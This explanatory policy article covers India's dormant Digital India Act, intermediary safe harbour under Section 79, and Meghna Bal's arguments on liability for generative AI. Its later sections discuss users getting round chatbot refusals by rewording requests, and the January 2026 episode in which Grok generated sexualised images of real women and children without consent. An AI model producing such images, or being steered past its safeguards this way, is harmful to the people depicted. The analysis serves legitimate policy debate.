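# Meghna Bal on India's Proposed Digital India Act and Its Treatment of AI

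## The plan to replace India's IT Act, and who Meghna Bal is

The Digital India Act is a proposed law that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced in 2022 and outlined publicly in March 2023. MeitY meant it to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on online activity, and to cover subjects the IT Act barely touches, including online gaming, app stores and artificial intelligence. The proposal never became law, but the questions MeitY raised with it remain unresolved, especially whether online platforms should be legally liable for what their users post and how far the state should go in regulating AI systems.

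Meghna Bal, a lawyer who directs the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, has written about both the proposed Digital India Act and AI. Most of her known columns are about AI and the notices that India's IT ministry, MeitY, sends to technology companies. They barely mention the proposed Act, so attributing views on it to her takes some care.

### What the IT Act covers and how Section 79 works

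Parliament passed the IT Act to give electronic commerce a legal basis. The Act mainly recognises electronic records, transactions and signatures, which MeitY later called a "limited mandate" in slides arguing for a new law. The law has since expanded to include rules on data security, a procedure for blocking websites, a national computer emergency response team, and a set of offences for the police to investigate.

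Section 79 is the most important provision for platforms. It gives an "intermediary" safe harbour, meaning conditional immunity from liability for other people's content. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service relating to that record. The current definition dates from a 2008 amendment, according to the think tank DeepStrat (2023). It covers telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* also includes social media sites among intermediaries, and traces the present immunity to the same amendment.

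Suppose someone uploads a defamatory video to a video-sharing site. The uploader is liable for it, but the site is not if it meets the conditions in Section 79(2). The site must either do no more than provide access to a system that transmits or stores other people's information, or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence", which the statute leaves the government to define by rules. MeitY first issued such rules in 2011, and did so again in 2021 with the Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code (the IT Rules).

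Under Section 79(3), an intermediary loses the immunity if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also loses the immunity if it has "actual knowledge" or a government notice that someone is using material on its system to break the law, and does not promptly take the material down.

Under the 2011 rules, a written complaint from an affected person was enough to give a platform "actual knowledge", and the platform then had 36 hours to act. The company had to decide for itself whether the post was unlawful, and deleting it was always the easier choice. The Supreme Court changed this in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), a judgment better known for striking down Section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. The court kept Section 79 but narrowed it, holding that an intermediary has actual knowledge when it learns of a court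 order to remove the material, or when the government or one of its agencies notifies it. The order or notice must also rest on one of the grounds for restricting speech that Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows, such as public order or defamation. The judges reasoned that companies like Google and Facebook could not be expected to judge which requests were legitimate when they receive millions of them.

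So a platform no longer loses its immunity over a private complaint, but it still can over an official notice. The government's yearly requests to take down posts and accounts rose from 471 in 2014 to 6,775 in 2022, according to parliamentary records first reported by the Washington Post and cited in Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024). How much the 2015 reading still protects platforms is now in dispute. In September 2025 a Karnataka High Court judge ruled against the social network X, which had challenged a government portal for sending official notices. The judge held that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 rules and did not simply carry over to those of 2021.

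The due diligence condition has also kept changing. In February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). MeitY published further draft amendments on 30 March 2026. PSA Legal's *Intermediaries* explains that these would make the ministry's guidelines binding on intermediaries. MeitY can change what platforms must do to keep safe harbour by rewriting the rules, without a vote on a new statute, which partly explains how the IT Act has lasted so long after the government declared it obsolete.

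### The Digital India Act, 2022 to 2026

In February 2022, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, said that India needed a "modern digital law". He named it the Digital India Act two months later at Bennett University, where he was inaugurating a centre for law and computing, according to Tech Observer's *Digital India Act to encompass modern digital ecosystem and cyberspace needs* (2022). The government saw it as the successor to the IT Act, alongside a telecom law and a data protection law.

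Predicted dates for a draft passed without one. *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'*, an early 2023 post by the digital rights campaign Save Our Privacy, lists them. In April 2022 Chandrasekhar said a concept note and proposals would be out "as early as May". In October he predicted an Act "for discussion at least by early 2023". In December he expected to take the bill to Parliament together with the data protection bill. That same month, an unnamed official told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that the ministry would probably miss its year-end deadline.

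Besides the delay, the Save Our Privacy campaign complained that the bill's name had never appeared in an official press release or an answer to Parliament, and that most of what the public knew about it came from unnamed officials. Those officials kept naming new subjects for it: AI, blockchain and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) in July 2022, the metaverse in November, quantum computing in December, and catfishing and gaslighting in January 2023. The campaign agreed that the IT Act needed updating but doubted that one bill could treat so many different harms with any nuance. It pointed to Britain, where the government had published a white paper on online harms in April 2019 and the resulting bill was still before the House of Lords almost four years later. It asked MeitY for a similar paper setting out the harms the government had in mind, the options it had weighed and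 their costs.

The government made the plan public in a slide deck, which Chandrasekhar presented in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. The Hindu described the event as the government formally outlining the Act. MeitY's slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), remain the fullest official statement of the plan.

Their case for a new law rests mainly on how much India's internet has changed. In 2000 India had 5.5 million people online, one type of intermediary, and familiar dangers such as hacking. By 2023 it had 850 million people online, many types of intermediary (including AI), and harms ranging from cyberstalking to disinformation. An annex lists the IT Act's shortcomings. The Act has little on users' rights, no separate approaches to illegal and merely harmful content, and no adequate rules for emerging technology, "high risk" automated decisions, or digital monopolies. It also lacks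 a single coordinated regulator and a quick way to settle disputes.

The index of the proposed Act lists ten parts: a preamble, principles, digital government, an open internet, online safety and trust (including user harm), intermediaries, accountability, the regulatory framework, emerging technologies with their "risks and guard rails", and miscellaneous provisions. Only the open internet, online safety, accountability and intermediaries have their own slides. The part on emerging technologies has none, but AI appears in all four of the parts that do. It is an innovation to safeguard under the open internet, a source of high-risk systems to define and regulate under online safety, a tool for companies to use ethically under accountability, and a class of intermediary in the part where MeitY also asked whether to keep safe harbour at all. MeitY did not explain how these four approaches fit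 together. They are in tension, because treating an AI service as an intermediary starts from the idea that the content is someone else's, while regulating it as a high-risk system starts from what the system itself does.

The slides are clearer about method. Parliament would enact governing principles, and the government would add detail through rules that it could "rapidly create, modify, and enforce". This has obvious appeal for a fast-moving technology. It also means the ministry would have written much of the substance after Parliament voted, as it already does under Section 79.

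MeitY set out five steps: a comparative study of foreign laws, a draft bill, consultations, a cabinet note, and the Act. Ten months after the first date Chandrasekhar had given for publishing proposals, the draft bill was still a future step.

The second public consultation took place in Mumbai on 23 May 2023. Chandrasekhar again asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all, and he promised the bill for early June, according to LatestLaws. No bill appeared that month. An undated headline on the government's Digital India website, still up in late 2025, reports him saying that the draft "is ready, will be out soon". In September 2023, MediaNama's *Draft Digital India Bill* coverage still called the bill "upcoming". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency must be a cornerstone of the Digital India Act* (2024) judged it "most likely shelved" until after that year's general election.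 In November 2024, after the election, PSA Legal's *Digital India Act* (2024) still described it as a proposal.

MeitY appears never to have published a draft of the Digital India Act, so commentators continued to discuss the slides and the minister's remarks. Meanwhile, the government kept treating the IT Act as the law to amend. Hindustan Times' *IT Act amendment proposed* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the home ministry proposed changing who may investigate offences under the Act, which suggests that the government did not expect to replace it soon. Parliament passed the other two bills in the original plan, on data protection and telecom, in 2023. No formal withdrawal of the Digital India Act has come to light, so it is safer to call it dormant than abandoned.

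The main argument for the Digital India Act has returned in narrower form. In June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the IT Act predated the rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. Chandrasekhar had made a similar argument about the internet in general four years earlier. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, went further and said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" for AI, but he declined to give a date. Neither man mentions the Digital India Act in The Pioneer's account of these remarks.

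### Meghna Bal and her writing

Bal is the director of the Esya Centre, where she was a fellow by September 2022 and later also head of research. She previously worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company, and before that she set up and ran the India office of Consensys, a blockchain company. Earlier, she was a junior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, according to New America's *Meghna Bal*, which also lists copyright, competition and AI among her research interests.

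Bal is also an advisor to Koan Advisory Group, a technology policy consulting firm in New Delhi, according to *Posts by Meghna Bal*, her author page at the news site ThePrint. Her columns disclose this affiliation. One of Koan's partners, Vivan Sharan, advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, and also sits on the Esya Centre's board, as inSIG's *Vivan Sharan* records. The think tank and the consultancy are therefore close, and large technology companies have an obvious interest in how India settles platform liability. This is relevant when Bal argues for lighter rules, but it doesn't make her arguments wrong, and nothing in the public record connects a particular column to a particular client.

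Her signed columns at ThePrint between 2023 and 2025 are these:

| Date | Column | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2023 | *India's place in AI race is tied to supercomputers* | Access to computing power |
| 25 September 2023 | *Deepfakes can cause geopolitical rifts* | State funding for detecting manipulated video |
| 22 December 2023 | *Telecommunications Bill 2023 is fit for the digital age* | The telecom law |
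| 4 January 2024 | *2024 will be the year of AI* | Predictions for the year |
| 6 March 2024 | *AI governance a delicate dance between innovation & oversight* | MeitY's 2024 advisory on AI |
| 18 March 2024 | *The Draft Digital Competition Bill 2024 wields a sledgehammer* | Competition law for digital firms |
| 12 December 2024 | *Winzo-Google dispute shows India's digital policy gaps* | The limits of the competition regulator's remit |
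| 8 April 2025 | *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok* | The chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI |

A signed piece on Grok also appeared at BasisPoint Insight a day before the one in ThePrint, under the name of Bal (2025).

Several of these columns deal with matters that MeitY had wanted the Digital India Act to settle. None has the Act in its title, and no signed text or quotation in which Bal discusses it by name has come to light. One may exist, since ThePrint alone has published fifteen of her columns. Her January 2024 column for ThePrint, *2024 will be the year of AI. Here's what to expect*, does not mention the Act, although one might most expect to find it there. Written ten months after the Bengaluru event, the column forecast how the previous year's AI debates would resolve. It covered the choice between small and large Indian language models, the copyright suits against OpenAI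 (she expected one-time settlements), and deepfakes in the coming elections.

Bal's comments on deepfakes came close to the subject of the Act. The government had sent social media companies an advisory on misinformation on 26 December 2023, and Bal thought that regulation aimed at deepfakes might follow. She expected neither to do much good. An undercover report by India Today had found a Delhi marketing agency willing to doctor politicians' speeches for a fee, and she concluded that "a bulk of the problem lies offline", with the people who make and sell the clips. Until the authorities shut those businesses down, she argued, rules for platforms would not stop the clips from spreading, least of all through encrypted chat apps. Her argument concerns where enforcement should start and rests on a single sting operation. It does not address whether a platform that ignores a notice about a deepfake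 should keep its immunity.

The only text from her circle that addresses the Act by name is *Roadmap for a Future-Ready Digital India Act*, a report the Esya Centre released in September 2022, before MeitY had shown anyone an outline. The centre's press release, *A Future-Ready Digital India Act for a USD Trillion Digital Economy* (2022), lists Bal as the media contact but lists no authors, so the report's recommendations, which include shared rule-making between state and industry, are the centre's. Bal was a fellow there at the time and now runs the centre, so she may well agree with them, but the release does not attribute them to her.

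## Whether platforms should keep safe harbour, and in what classes

On one slide of *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023*, under the heading "Intermediaries", MeitY lists e-commerce, digital media, search engines, gaming, AI, over-the-top platforms (streaming services), telecom service providers, ad-tech, and "SSMIs, etc". An SSMI, or significant social media intermediary, is a social network with more than five million registered users in India. After the list, MeitY notes a "need for separate rules for each class of intermediaries" and asks whether there should be safe harbour "at all".

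The two ideas are hard to combine. If Parliament abolished the immunity, intermediaries could no longer lose it for breaking the rules, so the rules for each class would need another penalty, such as fines. The classes also overlap. Amazon sells goods, streams films and runs an advertising business, so it would belong to at least three. A streaming service that commissions its own series does not store them on anyone else's behalf, so it is hard to call it an intermediary. The list does not name cloud storage, though "etc" may cover it.

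### The government's case against immunity

Sachin Dhawan, then at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, summarised the government's reasoning in *Safe Harbour Protection* (2023). The law gave platforms immunity because they began as "dumb pipes" that carried content from sender to receiver. They now curate what each user sees, so the government argued that they are no longer passive and probably no longer need the immunity.

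The description is fair for social networks, but the conclusion is less well supported. A company can rank a billion posts by how likely people are to click on them without knowing that one of them is libellous. MeitY's question also covered every intermediary, including telecom operators and web hosts, which don't rank content, so curation is no reason to take away their immunity. The IT Rules of 2021 had already limited the immunity, as The Hindu noted when it reported the proposal.

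The government could have relied more on the statute. A feed that pushes a post to strangers arguably chooses the recipients and selects the content, which would rule out one of Section 79's two routes to safe harbour. Paid advertising is a stronger example. In Trilegal's *Meta CSAM breach triggers calls for digital safety rules overhaul*, the lawyer Nikhil Narendran observes that platforms run advertisements through an algorithmic review before publication, target them and make money from them. He thinks the old assumption of a passive intermediary "sits uneasily" with that business, although he adds that the law on liability for advertisements is still not entirely clear.

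Chandrasekhar's second argument was about anonymity. According to The Leaflet, he told Business Standard that people who break the law online are untraceable, which leaves the government to protect whoever they have hurt. He wanted to drop safe harbour completely and make platforms responsible for policing misinformation and illegal content. But if the problem is that victims cannot find the culprit, a law could instead make immunity depend on helping the authorities identify him. The Leaflet expected the bill to work roughly like that. This would be a smaller change, but it would still do harm, because anonymity also protects people with good reason to fear exposure. Dhawan cites a Delhi High Court case in which women who had used Instagram to accuse the artist Subodh Gupta of sexual harassment were able to stay anonymous.

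On 19 September 2023, MediaNama covered a report of a different plan, under which the government would give itself the power to issue safe harbour licences. Until then, companies had received the immunity by default. Digital Watch's *Indian government proposes stricter rules for internet companies' legal protections* attributes a similar "case-to-case basis" approach to an unpublished draft of the bill. Officials reasoned that platforms that influence content should not receive immunity automatically.

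Licensing would at least let the government treat a web host and a social network differently. But it would also make each company's immunity depend on the same government that sends it takedown notices. A platform that hoped to keep its licence would hesitate to challenge a notice in court, even an unjustified one. Abolishing safe harbour would expose companies to more lawsuits, but it would not give officials this leverage over them.

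### The case for keeping it

Dhawan objects to abolition mainly because he thinks platforms would delete too much. Like the judges in *Shreya Singhal*, he thinks platforms are unsuited to ruling on millions of takedown requests. He cites a study by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, which found that platforms complied mechanically with users' takedown requests to stay out of court. People who send frivolous requests face no penalty. Users hear nothing when a court or the government asks for the removal of material they posted, and Dhawan expects private complaints to work the same way. As an example from copyright law, which already allows private notices, he cites the music company T-Series, which once sent MySpace notices covering its entire catalogue.

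At the consultations, the government answered that a platform that does not want to be the arbiter of truth can go to court. Dhawan replied that a business will nearly always find it cheaper to delete the post.

His evidence comes from places where platforms kept at least some immunity, so his claim about what would happen without any is a prediction, though a plausible one, because a company with no immunity has more to fear from each complaint. His preferred rule offers less to people harmed by posts, who must first persuade a court or an agency to act. Outlook Business' *Riots, Frauds and Threats to Sovereignty* makes the case for them by comparing platforms to manufacturers, who would face ruinous lawsuits if a physical product caused such damage. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because users write the posts. It works better against the recommendation system, which the platform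 did make.

Industry and civil society groups had objected earlier, at a Broadband India Forum discussion in March 2023. Sur (2023), in *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*, reported that speakers accepted conditions on safe harbour but opposed removing it. Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, which had a great deal to lose, called safe harbour "core to the possibilities of the internet" and said the current global debate was about which due diligence duties to attach to it. He also warned against filling the Act with "executive discretion", a complaint that also applies to the later licensing plan. Amrita Choudhury of the internet policy group CCAOI and Saikat Datta, the chief executive of DeepStrat, were more concerned with the state. Choudhury wanted a mechanism to hold the state accountable, and Datta wanted narrowly defined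 grounds for surveillance.

Cutting back platforms' immunity is still being proposed, although the bill is no longer active. In *Accountability Not Liability*, Dhawan responds to Parliament's home affairs committee, which had complained that platforms are slow to remove illegal content and suggested weakening their immunity.

### What the Esya Centre and Bal have argued

The Esya Centre called for separate treatment of different intermediaries four years before MeitY did. MeitY had drafted changes to its 2011 rules that would have made every intermediary use automated tools to find and remove unlawful content. The centre objected in its *Response to the Draft Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines (Amendment) Rules), 2018* (2019). The last page of the response credits the centre's fellows and "Ms. Meghna Bal, a lawyer, and technology policy researcher", so the positions in it are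 partly hers.

The response's fifth principle is that regulations must be "graduated and differentiated" by class. The authors argued that intermediaries differ in size and function, so a single liability rule for all of them would be disproportionate and would become outdated. Their best example was the filtering duty, which would have applied to cyber cafes and regional news websites, some of which might have had to close because they could not afford the tools. The authors were also sceptical of crude thresholds. The draft put extra duties on intermediaries with more than five million users, about 1.43% of India's internet users by their count, and they could find no justification for that number.

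They also wanted MeitY to study the economics before it weakened safe harbour. They cited an estimate that lighter, or at least differentiated, compliance duties would raise the expected profit of successful Indian start-up intermediaries by 5%. Another estimate was that weaker safe harbour in the United States would eliminate more than 425,000 jobs and reduce GDP by $44 billion a year. The American figure is weak evidence about India, because it concerns a different law and comes from a study published by the Internet Association, a lobby group for large internet companies. The authors acknowledged that nobody had done comparable work on India.

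One passage is more distinctly Bal's, since a footnote traces it to a column she wrote for the news site Firstpost in December 2018. According to the passage, platforms' main commercial motive is to get users to generate data, and they resist laws that would make them police behaviour or collect less data. But under heavier liability they tend to over-enforce, at users' expense. After the United States made platforms liable for advertisements for sex in 2018, one large social network banned even implicit sexual solicitation. The passage concludes that rules should push platforms towards accountability, for example through more transparent reporting. This argument for safe harbour is based on users' rights and does not depend on trusting the companies.

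The centre's 2022 *Roadmap*, which its press release does not credit to Bal or any other author, came out more than five months before the Bengaluru presentation, so it cannot be a reply to the "at all" question. The release gives no method or figures. The centre found that parts of the IT Act make some uses of new technology illegal, and that existing definitions fit activities such as online gaming and autonomous cars poorly. It recommended:

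- a taxonomy of terms broad enough to bring every digital business, including future kinds, within MeitY's remit, with other ministries coordinating;
- co-regulation, because state-made rules go out of date and self-regulation can be too weak to work;
- specialised judicial oversight of digital governance measures, with an independent research body to support it;
- open consultations and published explanations when the government makes rules;
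- fewer confidentiality requirements around surveillance requests, so that companies can report on them in detail.

The release does not mention safe harbour or propose separate duties for each class. The taxonomy comes closest, but its purpose is to settle which ministry is in charge, not how much liability a company should carry. The release therefore gives no sign that the Esya Centre had changed its mind on either point since 2019. The Centre did become less keen on self-regulation. In 2019 it had urged the state to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, but by 2022 it was warning that such rules could be "watered down". Both texts show an interest in judicial oversight and openness from the state.

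Bal began her April 2025 ThePrint column on the chatbot Grok, *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, by explaining why safe harbour exists. Before generative AI, she wrote, content systems on the internet were either publishers or intermediaries. Publishers created their own content and were liable if it was unlawful. Intermediaries carried what their users created, so many countries shielded them from liability on certain conditions, chiefly that they had almost no part in creating the content. Governments later added duties, such as writing rules about what users may post and telling users about them.

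Bal's test for safe harbour is who *created* the content. By that test, a platform that ranks other people's posts still qualifies, and the government's curation argument fails. Bal does not draw this conclusion, and the history only introduces her discussion of AI. Her test is also simpler than the statute's, which covers selecting content as well as making it.

### DeepStrat's classification

In a 2023 paper for the Digital India Act consultations, DeepStrat proposed classifying intermediaries first by technical function, as the European Union does. The EU's Digital Services Act distinguishes between services that only transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it for users. DeepStrat would then classify intermediaries by type of service, considering how people use it, what could go wrong and how many users it has. It would put new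 technologies such as large language models in a separate category until regulators understand them better.

DeepStrat also doubted India's threshold of five million users, which it expected to become obsolete as platforms grew. It preferred a formula like the EU's, which classes a platform as "very large" once its users exceed a tenth of the population. A tenth of India's population is more than 140 million people, though DeepStrat left the actual number to further study.

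DeepStrat's most useful proposal was that India should punish non-compliance mainly with fines, and remove safe harbour only as a last resort after repeated breaches. In India, a procedural failure can expose a platform to lawsuits over what its users post. The EU treats procedural breaches separately from liability for users' posts, and punishes them with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. Relying on fines would make separate rules for each class workable, because the government could enforce a small duty with a small penalty. DeepStrat also wanted platforms to have a way to appeal against government orders.

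### One rule or several, in three cases

Suppose a former patient falsely accuses the dentist in Pune of reusing needles. He posts the accusation on a social network and keeps a copy in a private cloud folder. Suppose also that a trader lists counterfeit dental drills on an online marketplace.

Section 79 currently gives all three companies the same protection until they receive a court order or an official notice, provided they meet its other conditions. This is about right for the cloud company, since only the patient can read the folder. On the social network, thousands of people may read the post before the dentist gets her order. The protection is harder to defend for the marketplace, which may take a commission on every drill sold.

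If Parliament abolished safe harbour for everyone, the companies would lose a defence, but that alone wouldn't make them liable. The dentist would still have to show that defamation law applies to the network as well as to the patient. The network probably wouldn't wait to find out, and would start deleting accusations against dentists at the first complaint, including true ones. The cloud company would have a reason to scan its customers' private files, and the marketplace would check its sellers more carefully. DeepStrat worried about the seller checks because Amazon competes with many of the small businesses that rely on it, and the cost of checks could drive those businesses off the site. Buyers of dental drills might still think the checks were worth losing some sellers.

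Rules by class could require different things of each company. The network might have to tell the patient about the complaint and decide it within days, the marketplace might have to verify its sellers' identities, and the cloud company might have to act only when a court orders it to. DeepStrat's second sorting, by type of service and risk, separates the three companies, whereas sorting by technical function alone, as the EU does first, groups them together because they all host material for users.

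Even then, the boundaries between classes shift with how people use a service. If the patient shares his folder through a public link and ten thousand people open it, the cloud company is doing much of what the social network does. If he repeats the accusation in a product review, the marketplace is hosting the same libel. The classes would therefore have to be defined by activity, whereas MeitY's slide sorted them mostly by industry. One company would then have to follow several sets of rules, as DeepStrat accepted large platforms would.

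## Who is liable for what generative AI produces

When MeitY put AI on its 2023 list of intermediaries, it grouped chatbots and image generators with search engines and telecom companies. They fit badly there, because Section 79 protects a telecom company for carrying messages that other people wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about a politician supplies a dozen words, and the software generates the rest, so a defamatory poem is hard to call other people's content. But the company behind the chatbot did not choose the words as a newspaper editor would, and it may first learn of them from the complaint.

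Bal took up this problem in April 2025, after Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, caused an uproar with its answers to Indian users' questions about the country's political leaders. MeitY said it was talking to X about how Grok produced its replies and what data xAI had used to train it. In her column for ThePrint, Bal argued that Grok fits neither the publisher nor the intermediary model, because the user and the system both help to create the text. In *Grok*, an article for BasisPoint Insight, Bal (2025) described the difference in terms of control. Publishers control almost everything they put out, while intermediaries can do little in advance about what users post. Generative AI systems fall in between, with a "moderate ability to control content", because developers can make them refuse some requests but users can often trick them.

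"Moderate" is about right for a developer's control over any single answer, which no developer can fully predict, but it understates the developer's control over the whole range of answers. A social network starts with whatever its users upload, whereas an AI developer picks the training data, sets the filters and decides whether to offer a feature such as photo editing.

The user's contribution to the output also varies. A user who tells a chatbot to repeat a slander word for word has supplied all of it, while one who asks whether a particular dentist in Pune reuses needles, and gets a confident but false yes, has supplied none. Bal's account treats both as shared creation, but a sensible liability rule would have to distinguish between them.

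### Bal's four points

Bal starts with the Constitution, which lets the government restrict speech only on the eight grounds in Article 19(2). She cites a Supreme Court ruling from March 2025 that the government need not restrict speech merely because the majority might take offence. She adds that a competent court must decide whether a given text falls under one of the grounds. A rude answer about a minister is therefore not unlawful just because a chatbot wrote it.

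This is a useful reminder when a ministry is asking a company how its chatbot talks about politicians. But it overstates the courts' role in practice, because under *Shreya Singhal* a platform can also lose its immunity over an official notice. Article 19(2) limits what the state may forbid, but it doesn't settle who is liable for unlawful text, so the dentist would still not know whom to sue.

Bal concludes that one set of rules may not suit every use of generative AI, because context and intent differ. A historian writing about hate speech can lawfully ask a chatbot for examples, which is quite different from using one to produce and spread speech that incites violence. In the BasisPoint article, she adds that the same words might belong in a screenplay, and that it may often be better for courts to judge such cases afterwards than for regulators to set rules in advance.

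The example works well for a private chatbot. The historian and the agitator might receive the same paragraph and differ only in what they do with it, which the developer cannot see, so it makes sense to hold the agitator responsible. The example works less well when Grok replies publicly on X, because the text is published as soon as Grok generates it. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is also illegal to generate whatever the user's intent.

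Her third point is about chatbots built into platforms. Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop users sharing prohibited content. Bal asks whether Grok is part of X's intermediary service, and if so, whether it must refuse requests that conflict with those rules or with X's own guidelines. She also asks whether liability would differ for Perplexity, an AI service that operates on X but is owned by a different company, since Grok comes from X's parent company. She leaves these questions open.

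Lawyers have since given conflicting answers. Mondaq's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* emphasizes who owns the AI. A platform that builds its own AI chooses the training data and filters, and this control may make it a publisher. X would then be more likely to be liable for Grok's output than for Perplexity's.

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, look at what the AI does. The IT Act defines an intermediary in relation to a particular record, so a company can be an intermediary for some of its activities and not for others. When a user tags Grok under a post, Grok replies to something someone else wrote and leaves it unchanged. X could therefore argue that Grok provides a service related to the post, which the definition covers. A stand-alone chatbot has only the user's prompt to work on. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh doubt that this is enough,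 since almost any software that takes input could then claim to be an intermediary. By this test, Grok and Perplexity would be treated the same when they answer under the same post.

Their reading follows the statute closely, but it would give a libel that a user asked Grok to write under a public post a better claim to immunity than the same libel in a private chat, even though far more people would read the public one. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh reduce the problem by excluding from immunity claims that the AI invents rather than takes from the post or the user's instructions. Ownership still seems a better guide to who can fix a fault, because X can remove Perplexity from its site but cannot retrain Perplexity's model.

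### When a user defeats the safeguards

Bal's last point is about users who get round a developer's guardrails. When she was writing, one such guardrail was ChatGPT's refusal to recreate images of celebrities, which could violate their rights over their likeness. Sophisticated users can word their requests so that the system produces such content anyway. Developers find these attacks hard to foresee, so Bal suggests that they "may warrant regulatory concession and provision of safe harbour". In the BasisPoint article, she warns against "nuisance laws" that would make companies liable even when users deliberately seek harmful responses.

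This proposal is modest, and there is a good case for it. A user who works to get past a model's refusals wants the output that the developer tried to prevent. Developers would also have less reason to prevent such output if they were liable no matter what precautions they took.

But these attacks are hard to foresee only while they are new. Once a trick has circulated online, the developer can test for it, so its later use is foreseeable. The proposal also needs a minimum standard for safeguards, which Bal does not specify. Without one, it would favour careless companies, because users defeat weak filters more often than good ones.

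Others have suggested what to require. In JSA's *Grok misuse shows weak AI guardrails; experts call for tougher penalties*, the lawyer Akshaya Suresh asks for checks that block unlawful prompts and controls that stop the model producing illegal material if a prompt gets through. In *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*, Deshpande and Anam (2026) of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, want companies to hire people to attack their systems and to deal with abusive images in the training data.

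Jyotishi and Sawant, in *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, propose a safe harbour under consumer law for AI that meets certified safety standards. This comes closest to a workable version of Bal's idea, because a company could find out before launch whether it qualified. Certification would cost money, and Bal worries about small firms that cannot afford complicated compliance. She mentions 200 applications the government had received from AI start-ups. But a start-up might also struggle to pay for a lawsuit over whether its safeguards were "reasonable".

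Someone also has to decide whether a company has met the standard. Bal's preference for review after the event suggests that courts should decide. Judges can examine one failure closely and hear both sides, but a ruling may take years. MeitY can act within days but would be judging compliance with its own rules. It would be better for a technical body to publish the tests and for courts to settle disputes about whether a company had passed them. India's AI Safety Institute could publish the tests, since its work includes safety testing and drafting standards, according to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

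None of this helps when the user did nothing wrong. Bal mentions that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a customer incorrect information. She infers that platforms hosting AI tools might be liable for the information those tools give, but calls the position in India a "gray area" because the user and the AI create the content together. The case is a weak guide to Grok because the airline was using the chatbot to serve its own customers. It is also a poor example of shared creation, since the customer was relying on the chatbot for an answer, not trying to manipulate it.

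In India, Jyotishi and Sawant think such a customer could claim for a "deficient service" under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019. A company whose symptom checker gave bad medical advice might not be able to avoid liability with a "beta version" disclaimer. A consumer claim would avoid the argument over publishers and intermediaries, but it would hardly help the dentist, who was never the chatbot's customer.

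### The Grok images of January 2026

Around the start of 2026, X users publicly asked Grok to turn real photographs of women and children into sexually explicit images. Grok generated and shared at least 1.8 million non-consensual sexualised images in nine days, according to Daily Maverick's *Harmscapes* (2026). Deshpande and Anam trace the episode to an image generation and editing feature introduced in December 2024 and a "spicy mode" added in 2025.

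MeitY used its powers over platforms to ask whether an AI product, Grok, was safe. On 2 January it sent a notice to the chief compliance officer of X's Indian operations, according to S.S. Rana & Co.'s *Concerns mount around AI guardrails as Grok goes on an undressing spree*. The notice accused X of failing in its due diligence and gave the company 72 hours to report on what it was doing. Mondaq reports that MeitY also ordered a review of Grok's technical design and safety guardrails, and The Quint quotes its warning that X could not escape responsibility "simply by pleading safe harbour". X admitted failures and said it had taken down the offending images. The ministry found the reply "inadequate", Supreme Court Observer reports, and asked what Grok's architecture, data inputs and filters did to prevent such images.

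On Bal's reasoning, X's best defence would be that users had defeated Grok's safeguards. Commentators who disagree about almost everything else reject that account. Deshpande and Anam argue that the tool came out without enforceable safety obligations and that the abuse was easy to predict. Policy Circle's *Grok episode*, which opposes a new AI law, holds that guardrails existed but nobody applied them seriously, and that Grok processed prompts "without restraint". Either way, users hardly had to trick Grok. These are opinion pieces, not technical audits, but Grok produced about 200,000 images a day for nine days, which does not look like the work of a few skilled attackers. Bal's case for safe harbour, which she made nine months earlier, would therefore not have covered X.

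xAI later said it would stop Grok sexualising images of real people. 3PB's *Grok around and find out. Or not* notes media reports that users could still get round the restriction. Those users are closer to the ones Bal had in mind. By then, however, xAI knew exactly what people were trying to make, so it could not easily claim that the attempts were unforeseeable.

The episode also counts against relying mainly on courts after the event. No court could review 200,000 images a day, and a judgment would come long after strangers had copied them. Bal's objection to advance rules is strongest for speech that is lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. It is much weaker for sexualised pictures of real people who never agreed to them. Deshpande and Anam say that the central wrong is the lack of consent, and criticise Indian regulators for treating such images as obscenity. The distinction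 affects how a company should design its filter, because one that blocks only nudity might let a user put a colleague in a bikini. The software cannot check whether the colleague agreed, so the safest rule is to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph.

The title of Bal's September 2023 column on deepfakes recommends a different remedy, state funding for detection. Detection would help a newsroom decide whether a video of a foreign minister was genuine. It would have done little for the women in the Grok images, because the images appeared under Grok's own name and were humiliating whether or not anyone believed they were real.

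Policy Circle thinks existing law is enough if the government enforces it, including by withdrawing safe harbour from companies that repeatedly fail to comply. Deshpande and Anam reply, in effect, that MeitY could reach Grok only through X, and that a stand-alone chatbot might fall into a regulatory grey zone. Policy Circle is right that the images were already illegal, but a company that never had safe harbour can't be threatened with losing it. Such a company could face ordinary lawsuits, yet it might have no clear duty to test its product before release.

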